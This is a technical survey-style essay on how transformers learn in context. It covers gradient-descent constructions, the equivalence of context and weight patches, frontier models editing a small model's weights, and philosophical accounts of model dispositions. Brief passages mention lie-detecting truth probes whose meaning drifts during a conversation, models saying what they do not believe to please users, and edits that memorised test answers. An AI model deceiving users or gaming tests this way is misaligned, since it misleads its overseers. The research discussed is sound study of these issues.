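In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ Each $x_i$ was a random list of 20 numbers, and each $y_i$ was a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_i$. The 20 weights in the sum were drawn again for every prompt. I will call them the hidden rule, to distinguish them from the network's weights.

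With 20 examples the network's average error was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006. Least squares, the standard method and the best possible one here, reaches zero error with 20 examples.

Memorisation can't explain this. The network was trained on 32 million hidden rules, and an ideal memoriser that always picked the closest of them would still have an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 rules in training, the closest one gave an error of about 0.5, but the network did about as well as before, so it had learned a way of finding the rule. They also trained other networks to find rules that were small neural networks or decision trees instead of weighted sums.

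### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific procedure. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ with a single unknown number $w$. For $N$ examples, the average squared error and one gradient step from a starting value $w_0$ are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad w_1 = w_0 - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

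where $\eta$ is the step size. Let the examples be $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, with $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.4$. Then

$$w_1 = \frac{0.4}{2}\,(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 2$$

and the prediction at $x = 3$ is $2 \cdot 3 = 6$. The same prediction can be written without $w_1$, as a sum over the examples:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\eta}{N}\,y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}) = 0.2\cdot 2\cdot(1\cdot 3) + 0.2\cdot 4\cdot(2\cdot 3) = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6$$

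This is what an attention head computes if its keys are the $x_i$, its query is the new $x$, and its values are the $y_i$ times $\eta/N$. It differs from ordinary attention only in using the dot products directly, without the softmax that would exponentiate them and scale them to total 1. The network's weights store the step size and the procedure for multiplying the new $x$ by each $x_i$ and summing the $y_i$ weighted by those products. The weights do not change, and none of them stores the slope of 2.

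A step size of 0.4 happens to be right for these two examples. With $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$, which lie on the same line, the same step size gives a slope of 8 and a prediction of 24. Least squares would give 6 both times. This makes the hypothesis testable, because a layer that takes one gradient step should produce the same errors as gradient descent.

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this linear kind on ten-dimensional regression. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one well-tuned gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling. On inputs larger than those in training, its error grew just as gradient descent's did. I find the shared failure more persuasive than the shared success, since any good method would succeed on the training range.

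*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can do no better on this kind of problem than one step of gradient descent, which helps explain why training arrives at that solution.

The construction requires $x$ and $y$ to be in the same token, which isn't the case in real text. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network used its first layer to join each $x$ to its $y$ and its second to take the gradient step. The first layer of an induction head does a similar job, and the head's copying can be read as a special case of the gradient step. Suppose each $x_i$ is a token, $y_i$ is the token after it, and the vectors of different tokens are at right angles. For "zib kor mal zib", the product $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ is then zero except for the pair "zib, kor", so the sum returns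 "kor".

Gradient descent is well established for one linear layer, but for larger networks the safer claim is that they run some method of fitting. Von Oswald and colleagues found that several layers outperform the same number of plain gradient steps and match a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can also carry out ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, by updating an exact solution one example at a time. On eight-dimensional problems, their trained 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares and much less well with a single gradient step. They also recovered the fitted coefficients from activations in the network's late layers.

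### Whether pretrained language models do this

All of these networks were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the results show what a transformer can do, not what a model trained on ordinary text does. A network trained only on lists of $x$ and $y$ can be expected to learn regression.

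They also object to the constructed weights. In a model of LLaMA's width, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near as sparse. The factor $\eta/N$ would also require fixed weights to contain the number of examples in advance. Neither objection seems decisive. The construction is not unique, as von Oswald and colleagues note, because only certain products of the matrices matter, and rotating the coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Softmax resolves the second objection because it divides by a sum over the examples. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that, in classification, a softmax layer can take a gradient step in which nearby examples count for more and the step size adapts to the context. The one-layer networks trained in the paper behaved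 this way, though only on synthetic data.

The argument from order is harder to answer. A gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models are often very sensitive to order. One reply is that each token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, the construction then becomes online gradient descent, which takes the examples one by one. Order matters for that method, and with a constant step size it is not guaranteed to converge to the best solution. But Shen and colleagues had also compared prompting with two one-by-one methods, and LLaMA-7B was considerably more sensitive to the order of examples in its prompt than those methods were to the order of theirs.

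In their most direct test, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. For news classification, they compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took hundreds of examples to match prompting with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may be recognising a task it has already learned, which is the selection view.

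This is good evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on it. It bears less on the claim of von Oswald and colleagues, which concerns a small implicit model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned single value matrices as stand-ins for such a model, but acknowledge that they could not search all the candidates. They also concede that equivalence for every model and task may have been too strong a hypothesis to test.

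More recently, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain earlier attempts at a task together with their scores. They show that attention can weight the attempts by score in the same way as policy gradient, a method of training on rewards, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several pretrained models, attention correlated strongly with the scores, and outputs shifted towards the better attempts. However, a model that simply imitated the best examples would show much the same pattern, so these results do not settle the matter.

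Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive changes to a weight matrix counts as gradient descent on some loss, if one can choose the loss afterwards. Calling the changes gradient descent therefore explains something only when the loss is specified in advance, as it is in the regression experiments. For pretrained language models, nobody has yet identified such a loss and shown that the model's errors follow it. There is much better evidence that these models contain induction heads than that they run gradient descent, and the procedural view requires only that they run some procedure.

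### The same predictions by different steps

The procedural view and the selection view can both be true of one network. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes and the steps it takes to compute it, and Akyürek and colleagues borrow his distinction. The Bayesian mixture describes the network's output, and an induction head or a gradient step describes how the network produces it.

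Regression shows this in numbers. Suppose that slopes vary around 0 with variance 1, and that each $y$ includes noise of variance 1. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the Bayesian estimate of the slope is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

which predicts 5 at $x = 3$. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 uses the same formula, so a network that runs ridge regression is Bayesian in its predictions without representing any probabilities. One gradient step of size 1/3 also predicts 5 here. For $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$ it predicts 20, while the Bayesian prediction is about 5.7. Agreement on one context is therefore weak evidence about the steps, and agreement on all contexts would leave the steps open. Akyürek and colleagues found that their networks came closer to the Bayesian predictions as they grew wider and deeper.

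Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head, which finds the earlier "zib" first and then moves one position forward. In the small transformers of Musat and colleagues, the random starting weights determined which of several circuits for the same task became dominant. The selection view doesn't explain these differences, but it doesn't need to, since the behaviour is the same.

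The two views differ on whether a model can solve tasks that were absent from training. A fitting procedure can solve them, but a mixture over the training tasks alone can't. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of regression tasks in the training data. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's predictions followed the Bayesian ones for those tasks, and it failed on new ones. With enough tasks, it solved new ones by departing from the Bayesian optimum for its training tasks. For small transformers, the change came at roughly 2,900 tasks, which is consistent with the success of Garg and colleagues with 10,000.

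A defender of the selection view can answer that the second network is still Bayesian, but with a prior that covers all possible slopes. That may describe its predictions accurately, but it gives up an important part of the mixture's derivation, which took the prior from the training data. A finite list of tasks gives any slope not on it a probability of zero, so the wider prior must come from somewhere else, presumably from which procedures a transformer of limited size learns most easily.

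A network can also combine the two. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) solved a simplified attention model exactly and found that its prediction is the sum of two parts. One part comes from linear regression on the examples, and the other depends on what the model learned in pre-training. In some conditions, the model could improve on familiar tasks only by becoming less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

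## The view that context and weight changes are interchangeable

In the linear networks of von Oswald and colleagues, reading examples has the same effect as taking a gradient step on a small model inside the activations. The third view claims more broadly that any context, with or without examples, does what some change to the model's own weights would do. If so, what a model has stored and what its prompt supplies differ only in where the information is held. Pasting a company's style guide into a prompt and fine-tuning the model on it would be two ways of making the same change. Behrouz and colleagues even call pre-training a form of in-context learning, in which the context is the entire training set and the layers compress it into their parameters.

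A lot depends on the order of two words, "every" and "some". Write $\theta$ for the weights, $C$ for the context and $x$ for the query that follows it. Context would be mere bookkeeping if, for every context, some single set of weights $\theta_C$ gave the same answers without it:

$$p_{\theta_C}(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid C, x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

It is much easier to find weights $\theta_{C,x}$ that do this for one query, and new ones when the query changes. Dherin and colleagues proved that such query-specific weights can be found.

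### A patch for one query

Take a transformer block and ignore its residual connections for the moment. Attention turns the query token into a vector, which is $A(x)$ without the context and $A(x) + d$ with it, so $d$ is the change that the context makes. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix $W$. To get the contextual result without the context, $W$ needs an added matrix $M$ such that

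$$(W + M)\,A(x) = W\,(A(x) + d), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad M\,A(x) = W d$$

The following matrix satisfies the condition:

$$M = \frac{W d\, A(x)^{\top}}{|A(x)|^2}$$

Multiplying the weight change by $A(x)$ produces $A(x)^{\top}A(x) = |A(x)|^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $Wd$. Everything after $W$ then receives the same input as before, so the block's output is exactly the same. This requires only that $A(x)$ is not zero.

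For example, let $W$ be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, let $A(x) = (1, 0)$, and let the context change this vector to $(1, 1)$. Then $d = (0, 1)$ and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + M)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

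It is not surprising that such a matrix exists, because an $n$-by-$n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries and matching one output vector imposes only $n$ conditions on them. Infinitely many matrices would work, and Dherin and colleagues chose the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Real blocks also have a residual connection that carries the attention output, including the change $d$, around the MLP, so the full patch must add $d$ to the bias at the end of the block. The proof then extends to any number of layers, because once the first patched block gives the right output, the second receives the right input. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs of the patched and original blocks agreed to about one part in a million.

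*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to any token position and any block. However, many current models have no bias to absorb $d$. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that other parameters can absorb it. In Google's Gemma models, a trained vector scales the MLP's output entry by entry, and changing this vector accounts for $d$. They give similar constructions for Llama and for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLPs. The method would fail for a block that normalises the MLP's output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale, but they know of no real model like this.

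Goldwaser and colleagues also tested their weight patches on Gemma 3 1B, using a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same tokens without the prompt as the original model did with it. With 16-bit arithmetic, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. But they computed a new set of patches for every token, and each set had to incorporate the prompt and everything generated so far.

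### The same patch on a second query

For a second query with $A = (0, 1)$, the patched matrix from the example returns $(0, 1)$, the same as the unpatched matrix. If the context would have shifted this query by $(0, 1)$ as well, the correct result was $(0, 2)$. For a query with $A = (2, 0)$, the patch adds $(0, 2)$ where the context would add only $(0, 1)$. In general, the patch's effect on a query is proportional to the dot product of that query's vector and the one the patch was made for.

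Dherin and colleagues count it as an advantage that the patch does not affect unrelated inputs. That would help when correcting a single fact, but a prompt such as "answer in French" is supposed to affect every query that follows it.

A better choice is the matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which adds $(0, 1)$ to both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. But it adds $(0, 2)$ to their sum, $(1, 1)$, and no other matrix can fix this, because a matrix's effect on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ determines its effect on every other vector. So no change to $W$ can exactly reproduce even a context that shifts every query by the same amount. Adding a constant vector after $W$ would reproduce that shift.

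In a real transformer, the shift also varies, because each query attends to the context differently. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) splits the effect of worked examples on an attention head into three parts. The head picks up information from the examples, it attends less to the query's own tokens, and the examples may change those tokens' representations. All three can vary from token to token.

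Dherin and colleagues accept that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update is likely to represent a context exactly. They call their updates "implicit" because the model never computes them. An ordinary run with the context only gives the same output that a run with patched weights would give. Finding the patch requires running the model with the context first, to get $d$. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly caution that a patch's ability to absorb the context does not show that the model runs a learning algorithm of this kind.

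This reply is sound, but it concedes most of the bookkeeping claim. The equivalence also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, and for recurrent layers as well as attention. It therefore cannot explain why trained transformers learn from context and untrained ones do not, which makes it as uninformative here as the claim that the weights determine all of a model's behaviour. The patches also do not show where a model handles its context, because the last layer alone could in theory absorb all of it, as Goldwaser and colleagues point out.

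How the patches change as the context grows is more informative, because it differs between networks. On regression problems, Dherin and colleagues found that each new example changed the patch less than the previous one did when the layer used attention, but that the patches never settled when the layer was recurrent. When they fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples, the updates pointed in much the same direction as the implicit ones. This is evidence that the two kinds of learning are similar, though only for small networks trained on regression. Shen and colleagues had found that prompting LLaMA-7B and fine-tuning it on the same examples gave quite different results.

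### Where one fixed change is exact

In one family of models the stronger claim is true. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a query $q$ weights each value $v_i$ by the plain product of $q$ with the key $k_i$:

$$\sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q$$

The matrix in brackets does not depend on the query. The tokens of a context contribute a fixed matrix to it, and a model that stored this matrix would give the same output for each query as it would with the context in its input. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a bias term to each attention layer. These terms amount to about 1% of the model's parameters. The terms for several contexts can be added together, and deleting them restores the original model.

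Chen and colleagues had to add parameters because no change to the existing ones would work. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ act only on tokens that are present. If the rest of the input is all zeros, its keys and values are zero whatever these matrices contain, while the context would still have contributed something. This result is compatible with the theorem that Dherin and colleagues offer as a counterpoint, which shows that changing the existing MLP weights can reproduce a context's effect exactly. Their change works for one query at a time, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted one change that would work for every query.

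The construction fails for ordinary attention because of the softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between one context token and one other token whose score is 0. A context token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention. Doubling the score to 4 raises this to 98%, whereas in linear attention it would double the token's contribution. *When Thoughts Become Memory* shows that, in general, a context acts on each head like a weight update whose step sizes the model recomputes for every query, while fine-tuning makes one fixed update. The conversion by Chen and colleagues is only approximate for GPT-2, which uses softmax.

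### Approximating a context with one change

A single patch that approximates the context's effect may be good enough in practice. Dherin and colleagues suggested computing the patches for a set of sample queries and finding the one matrix that best reproduces their effects, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, accuracy on new queries with the thought patch approached accuracy with the full context as the sample grew from 1 to 100 queries.

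Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turned this into a method for language models. It has two ingredients. The first is a vector, the average of the changes $d_i$ that the context makes over the sample queries. The second is a matrix, chosen by least squares:

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W d_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention output for query $i$ without the context. For the three queries $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, each shifted by $(0, 1)$, the matrix has rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2/3, 2/3)$. It shifts the second coordinate by 2/3 for the first two queries and by 4/3 for the third, so it is off by a third each time. The average vector is exact here, because the shift is constant. The formula for the vector also explains why researchers who steer models by adding averaged activations often succeed.

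On Gemma 3 1B, how well the patch replaced the instruction varied widely by task. For adding or multiplying short lists of numbers, the patched model without the instruction scored 100%, the same as the original model with it. For translating French to English it scored 93% against 97%, and for naming capitals only 48% against 79%. Missing knowledge cannot explain the last gap, because the original model names the capitals when the prompt asks for them. Mazzawi and colleagues also wrote made-up dictionaries into the weights. Accuracy was 100% for up to four entries and 91% for 32, but it dropped sharply when a question used a different template from the one used to compute the patch.

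*PatchKV* (2026) keeps a compressed record of the context's keys and values, and uses a similar patch only to make up for some of what the compression lost.

An older method, context distillation, skips the algebra and trains the weights directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it as a model learning from itself. The teacher is the model with the context $c$ in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make the two agree over many queries $x$, for example by minimising

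$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. A single query would train the student for that query alone, which is the problem of the patch again. In a newer version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student first writes an answer without the context, and training then moves its probabilities towards the teacher's on that answer.

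Distillation is slow because each new context needs its own round of training. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces distillation to work by Askell, Snell and their colleagues in 2021 and 2022. The paper instead trains a single mapping that converts any context in one step.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* gives a lower limit on the size of a fixed replacement for context. To answer just as the model would with the context, the replacement must store at least as many bits about the context as those answers reveal. In one test, GPT-2 was given one of 4,096 possible tables of facts, and its answers revealed 5.14 bits about which table it was, so a replacement would have to store at least that many. Within that limit, weight changes can come close to matching context. For one linear regression problem that the paper solves exactly, fine-tuning for five or more gradient steps needs only 1% to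 6% more examples to match ideal learning from context.

These results all concern replacing a context with weights. Interchangeability would also require that every change of weights can be replaced by some context, and none of the results establishes that. A case in *Doc-to-LoRA* suggests an asymmetry. It reports transferring what a vision-language model had extracted from images into the weights of a text-only model, which could then classify the images even though it could not have taken them as context.

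### Frontier models as editors

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas asked frontier models to write a context into another model's weights. Each frontier model received sixteen examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals or doubling a number, and had to make Qwen2.5-0.5B do the task with no examples in the prompt. It could read and overwrite any of Qwen's 494 million parameters in Python, but it could not compute gradients and could run Qwen at most 50 times.

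The unedited model scored at most about 3% without examples. With the sixteen examples in its prompt, it averaged 89.3% over the six tasks, and the finished edits scored between 88.5% and 93.0%. Skianis and Likas then changed the prompt's wording from "Input" and "Output" to a question-and-answer form.

| How the model got the examples | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Accuracy, new wording (%) |
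|---|---|---|
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 13.4 |
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 31.1 |
| Edits by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 16.0 |
| Edits by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 86.5 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one matrix, rank one | 88.2 | 48.1 |

Context and weight changes look interchangeable on the original wording, but clearly not on the new wording. The editors' changes explain much of this difference. Skianis and Likas read 87 finished updates, of which 32 had the key-value form that Geva and colleagues described. In these, the editor took over a nearly unused MLP unit and gave it a key that detects the end of the prompt's format, with the task vector as its value. The unit then adds the task vector whenever the format appears.

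These units are as close as anything in a real model to a pattern that stays inactive until a context activates it. The largest unit in each working edit of this kind had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks, which share the same format, and 0.00 on ordinary text. So most of the units respond to the prompt's layout and hardly to the task, and they do not activate when the layout is new.

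When Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra in advance about four wordings, the average accuracy of its weight edits across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five other wordings it had not been told about, the edits scored 21%, fine-tuned models scored between 17% and 30%, and prompting scored 80%. The brittleness therefore comes from fitting weights to a few wordings, whether by hand or by gradient descent. Prompting avoids it because the examples in the prompt can use the same new wording as the query.

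The average accuracies of 88.5% to 93.0% on the original wording leave out runs that the editors did not finish. If these runs are counted as they stood, Opus 5.5 drops to 80.5%. Most editors also supplied examples from their own knowledge, and some of these were in the hidden test. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the sixteen given pairs, Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, while Fable 5.1 reached 79.5% on a single split of the data.

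Context distillation reached 88.0% on the original wording, whereas a patch built from the formula of Dherin and colleagues and averaged over the sixteen examples reached only 13%, as one would expect if averaging patches for different queries does not produce a useful patch. Skianis and Likas warn that a better implementation might score higher, and they did not test the least-squares method of Mazzawi and colleagues.

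In another experiment, Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon a description of each task and the test inputs, without the answers. Every edit it made scored 100% on those inputs. For doubling and adding seven, Gemini had written circuits that worked on digits, and these also scored 100% on new numbers. For antonyms, capitals and translation, it had stored the answers one by one, and the edits scored between 0% and 17% on new words. With sixteen labelled examples, its edits for capitals scored 97% on new countries, because a task vector can use capitals already stored in the model. An edit can thus add a table of answers, add a rule or select an existing ability, and all three look the same on the inputs used to make the edit.

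Other work is less optimistic about such edits. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 42 tasks and concluded that frontier models cannot yet patch language models. This may be compatible with Skianis and Likas's results, because they used short tasks that the small model could already do with examples in its prompt. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises a separate doubt, that an editor may find a successful change by search rather than by understanding the network. This matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to read behaviour from weights, but little for interchangeability, since a change found by search is still a change of weights.

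### Models that change their weights during use

In current designs, the weights stay fixed while the model answers, but Behrouz and colleagues argue in *Nested Learning* that they don't have to. They describe a model as a set of parts that each learn from their own stream of data at their own rate. In a transformer, these rates are at the two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token, which they call an infinite update rate, while the MLPs have a rate of zero once training ends.

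The same description applies to training. Gradient descent receives training examples and errors, and attention receives the tokens of a prompt. On their account, both compress what they receive into some kind of memory. This is the most general form of the third view, and it treats the boundary between weights and context as a difference in speed.

To fill the gap between the extremes, Behrouz and colleagues replace the single MLP with a "continuum memory system" of several MLPs that update at different rates. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned, while the slow ones keep it for longer. If a fast MLP loses something, the model may recover some of it from a slower one. They combine this system with a component that learns how to update itself, and call the resulting model Hope. They report promising results on learning a new language, answering questions about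 a new body of text, and finding information in long inputs.

The claim that the distinction between context and weights is only bookkeeping fits such models far better than it fits an ordinary transformer. In linear attention, a simple case, the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ changes with every token and then acts on each query as a weight matrix would, so whether to call it an activation or a weight is a matter of convention. The difference in speed still matters, because a fact in a fast memory disappears after a while, whereas one in a slow memory can affect later conversations that never mention it.

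For a model like Hope, the function $p(y \mid x)$ also has to include the time, because the model's weights may differ between morning and evening, even if the prompt is the same. Predicting what such a model will do requires its current weights and an account of how new text changes them, since the results of an earlier examination may no longer hold.

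## The view that behaviour belongs to weights and context together

On the fourth view, a model's behaviour depends on its weights and context together, just as dissolving takes both salt and water. Dry salt is soluble, meaning that it would dissolve if put in water, and the weights similarly give a model the ability to write a sonnet if asked. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the sonnet was already in the weights before anyone requested it, because it comes from the weights and the request together.

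Part of this view is close to a matter of logic, since a model produces nothing without an input. The view becomes more interesting when its holders add the empirical claim that context also changes what the parts of the model do. Whether salt dissolves depends on what it is dropped into, but its crystal structure beforehand does not. But if a direction in a model's activations marks true answers at the start of a conversation and false ones at the end, nobody can say what the direction means without naming the context.

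### Dispositions, bases and masks

Philosophers call properties like solubility dispositions. Gilbert Ryle explained them in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with conditional statements. Sugar, for example, is soluble if it would dissolve when placed in water. Ryle also pointed out that many dispositions can show in different ways. A proud person may boast, refuse help or snub a neighbour, depending on the situation.

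David Lewis gave a more careful definition in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). An object is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if it has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if it received $s$ and kept $B$ for long enough, $s$ and $B$ together would cause $r$. $B$ is the basis of the disposition. For salt, the basis is the way the ions are bound in the crystal. For a model of a given architecture, the basis is the weights, the stimulus is the context, and the response is the output. On this definition, the disposition belongs to the object, but the basis in the object and a stimulus from outside it together cause the response.

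Lewis required the object to keep $B$ because of a problem case from C. B. Martin, in which a device makes a dead wire live as soon as anything touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is not live before then. A prompt cannot change an ordinary language model in this way, because the weights stay the same while the model reads. It could happen in a design like Hope, where a test question might alter the weights it was meant to test.

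In 1992, Mark Johnston raised a different problem: a behaviour can fail to appear under what look like the right conditions even though the disposition is there. For example, a fragile glass cup with packing inside it may survive a hard knock, although the glass is as fragile as ever. The packing masks the disposition. Lewis's requirement doesn't solve the problem, because the cup keeps its structure throughout.

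Similarly, the small network of Musat and colleagues got most of its memorised pairs wrong, although its table of them was almost perfect. One could say that the network is disposed to complete these pairs and that its copying rule masks the disposition. But Johnston's packing is separate from the glass, whereas the copying rule is in the same weights as the table, so one could equally say that the table has the disposition and the network as a whole lacks it.

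If a user declares that today is opposite day, a model will start giving false answers to easy questions. The instruction may mask the model's disposition to answer truthfully, as packing masks a glass cup's fragility, or it may give the model a new disposition. Examining the glass would show that the packed cup is still fragile, because packing doesn't change the glass. An instruction doesn't change the model's weights either, but it does change the activations, so whether it masks the old disposition or creates a new one depends on what happens to them.

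### Whether models have stable dispositions

Some philosophers explain belief and desire through dispositions. According to Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies such theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files of memories and plans. The initial description of one such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

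Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for the agent's desire is the sentence in its memory file, which the program passes to the language model. This is a clear case of a disposition that belongs to weights and context together. With a different sentence in the file, the same weights would produce a different plan, and with untrained weights, the model could not use the sentence to plan at all.

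Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more doubtful about language models in general. They argue that models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act. Coding agents are good evidence that they do, because these agents divide a goal into steps, run tests and revise the plan when a step fails. But the user sets the agent's goals, and a typical session starts with no memory of earlier sessions. They consider instability the most serious threat to the claim that models have such dispositions, since slightly rewording a question can lead to very different behaviour.

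They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. In that case, the disposition belongs to the weights and the context together. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers. The disposition then belongs to the weights, and models sometimes say what they do not believe.

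The idea of separate agents has a simple mathematical form. Hold the conversation so far, $C$, fixed and let only the next query $x$ vary:

$$p_C(y \mid x) = p(y \mid C, x)$$

Each context $C$ turns the same weights into a different function from queries to answers. The weights are like a piece of unmagnetised iron, which does not pick up nails but can be magnetised so that it does. Both are disposed to acquire new dispositions. A model partway through a conversation is like the iron after it has been magnetised.

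Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, call these the model and the instance, and measured how much the two differ. They first tested whether models are stable enough to have beliefs. For each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, they asked a model 16 questions, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

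For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These models also made similar decisions whether a choice was framed as a bet, a probability threshold or a penalty for errors, while weaker models' decisions often changed with the framing. These results are good evidence against the worry about instability, but they cover only yes-or-no questions with a single decision.

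To separate the instance from the model, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. So what these models are disposed to say about a case comes partly from their weights and the description of the case, and partly from text they have just written.

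Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reach a similar conclusion about values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treat the values a model expresses as the joint product of its weights, the prompt and its reasoning. Answers varied from query to query, but around a fairly fixed centre. For 11 of 21 representative models, they varied less than the answers of people in any one country. Some of the variation did not come from context. On a task of choosing emojis, two models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries when the prompt was exactly the same, which is ordinary randomness in sampling from $p(y \mid x)$ for a single $x$.

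### A truth probe during a conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein remark that a model's lasting representations would be in its weights and its current ones in its activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the current ones. Earlier researchers had found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, and some hoped to use them to detect lies. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on, mainly using Gemma 3 27B.

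They prepared yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have chosen.

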